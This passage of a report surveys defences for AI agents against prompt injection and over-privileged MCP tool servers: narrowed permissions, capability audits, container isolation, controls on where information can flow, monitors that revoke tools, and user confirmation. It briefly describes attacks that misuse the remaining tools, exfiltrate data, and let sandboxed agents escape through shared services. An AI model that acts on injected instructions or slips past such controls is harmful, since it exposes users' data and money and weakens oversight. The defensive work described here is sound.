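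Narrow permissions are the most general measure. In a test with 54 attack tasks, Zhu and Wang hid the tools that each request didn't need. The share of tasks in which the model proposed something unsafe fell from 92.6% to 70.4% for Qwen3-Next-80B, and from 50.0% to 44.4% for GPT-OSS-120B. Hiding tools isn't enough, because an attack can misuse the ones that remain. It also requires somebody to foresee what each task will need. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), fixed limits on actions give strong guarantees but make agents less flexible.

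An operator must know what a server can do before narrowing its permissions. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents a program that searches a server's code and tool definitions for signs that it can run commands, write files or use the network. The program can also run the server in an isolated container, send it hostile inputs and record its behaviour. It flagged 367 of 491 samples from MCPTox, most often for writing files. In a test on nine deliberately vulnerable servers, the program identified all nine by running them, but its search found only the two written in Python because it can't yet analyse JavaScript, the language of the other seven.

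These results are less impressive than they look. Five of the JavaScript servers received the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, although one had outdated packages and another imitated a trusted name. The program may have been reacting to something all such servers do. Huang and colleagues report no tests on harmless servers that would settle this. Their study supports checking a server's capabilities before installation, but it doesn't show how many real servers have more access than they need.

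Isolation limits the damage from servers that run on the user's computer. Huang and colleagues recommend containers that restrict network access and expose only the necessary folders, preferably read-only. A file-search tool in such a container couldn't change a folder's permissions, and a PDF converter without network access couldn't upload documents. Isolation takes extra setup, and some legitimate features will fail until the operator grants more access. It also has to cover shared services, because sandboxed agents can get out through a service that accesses the internet for them, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes. The user can't isolate a server that runs on its supplier's computers.

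Google similarly restricts Chrome's agent to websites relevant to the task, which makes it harder to send data to an unrelated site. The restriction interferes little with paying a bill on one site but more with comparing hotels on twenty. Another form of isolation is to process untrusted text in a separate context. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* considers this effective but says it makes it harder to combine information from several sources.

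*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven real attacks, and all of them involved a failure to control where information could go. An application can limit outgoing data by allowing only known destinations, or by labelling private data and stopping it from leaving. Labels are hard to use with a language model because it mixes everything it reads, so the safe assumption is that each output contains information from every input. After a few steps, the agent may not be allowed to send anything.

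A monitor can also take tools away once the agent has read untrusted content, as *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes. If applied strictly, this rule would stop an agent from paying any invoice that arrived by email, because the agent would lose `send_payment` when it opened the message. An exception could restore payments to saved accounts. Policies on releasing private data also need exceptions, which somebody must write for each task. No limit of this kind would protect the confidential contract, because the user asked for a translation and the translator has to receive the text. The user could remove names and figures first, but that would take extra work and might make the translation worse.

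The last measure is to ask the user before an irreversible action. Google tells websites to set `consequentialHint` on tools that book travel or transfer money, so the browser can ask for confirmation. A dishonest site can leave the hint out, so the application should keep its own list of such actions. If confirmation is required, the agent can't finish while the user is away, and people who see too many requests approve nearly all of them. For the hotel, one prompt with the name, total price and cancellation terms would be enough. The agent could also choose a booking with free cancellation, which may cost more but gives the user time to notice a bad choice.
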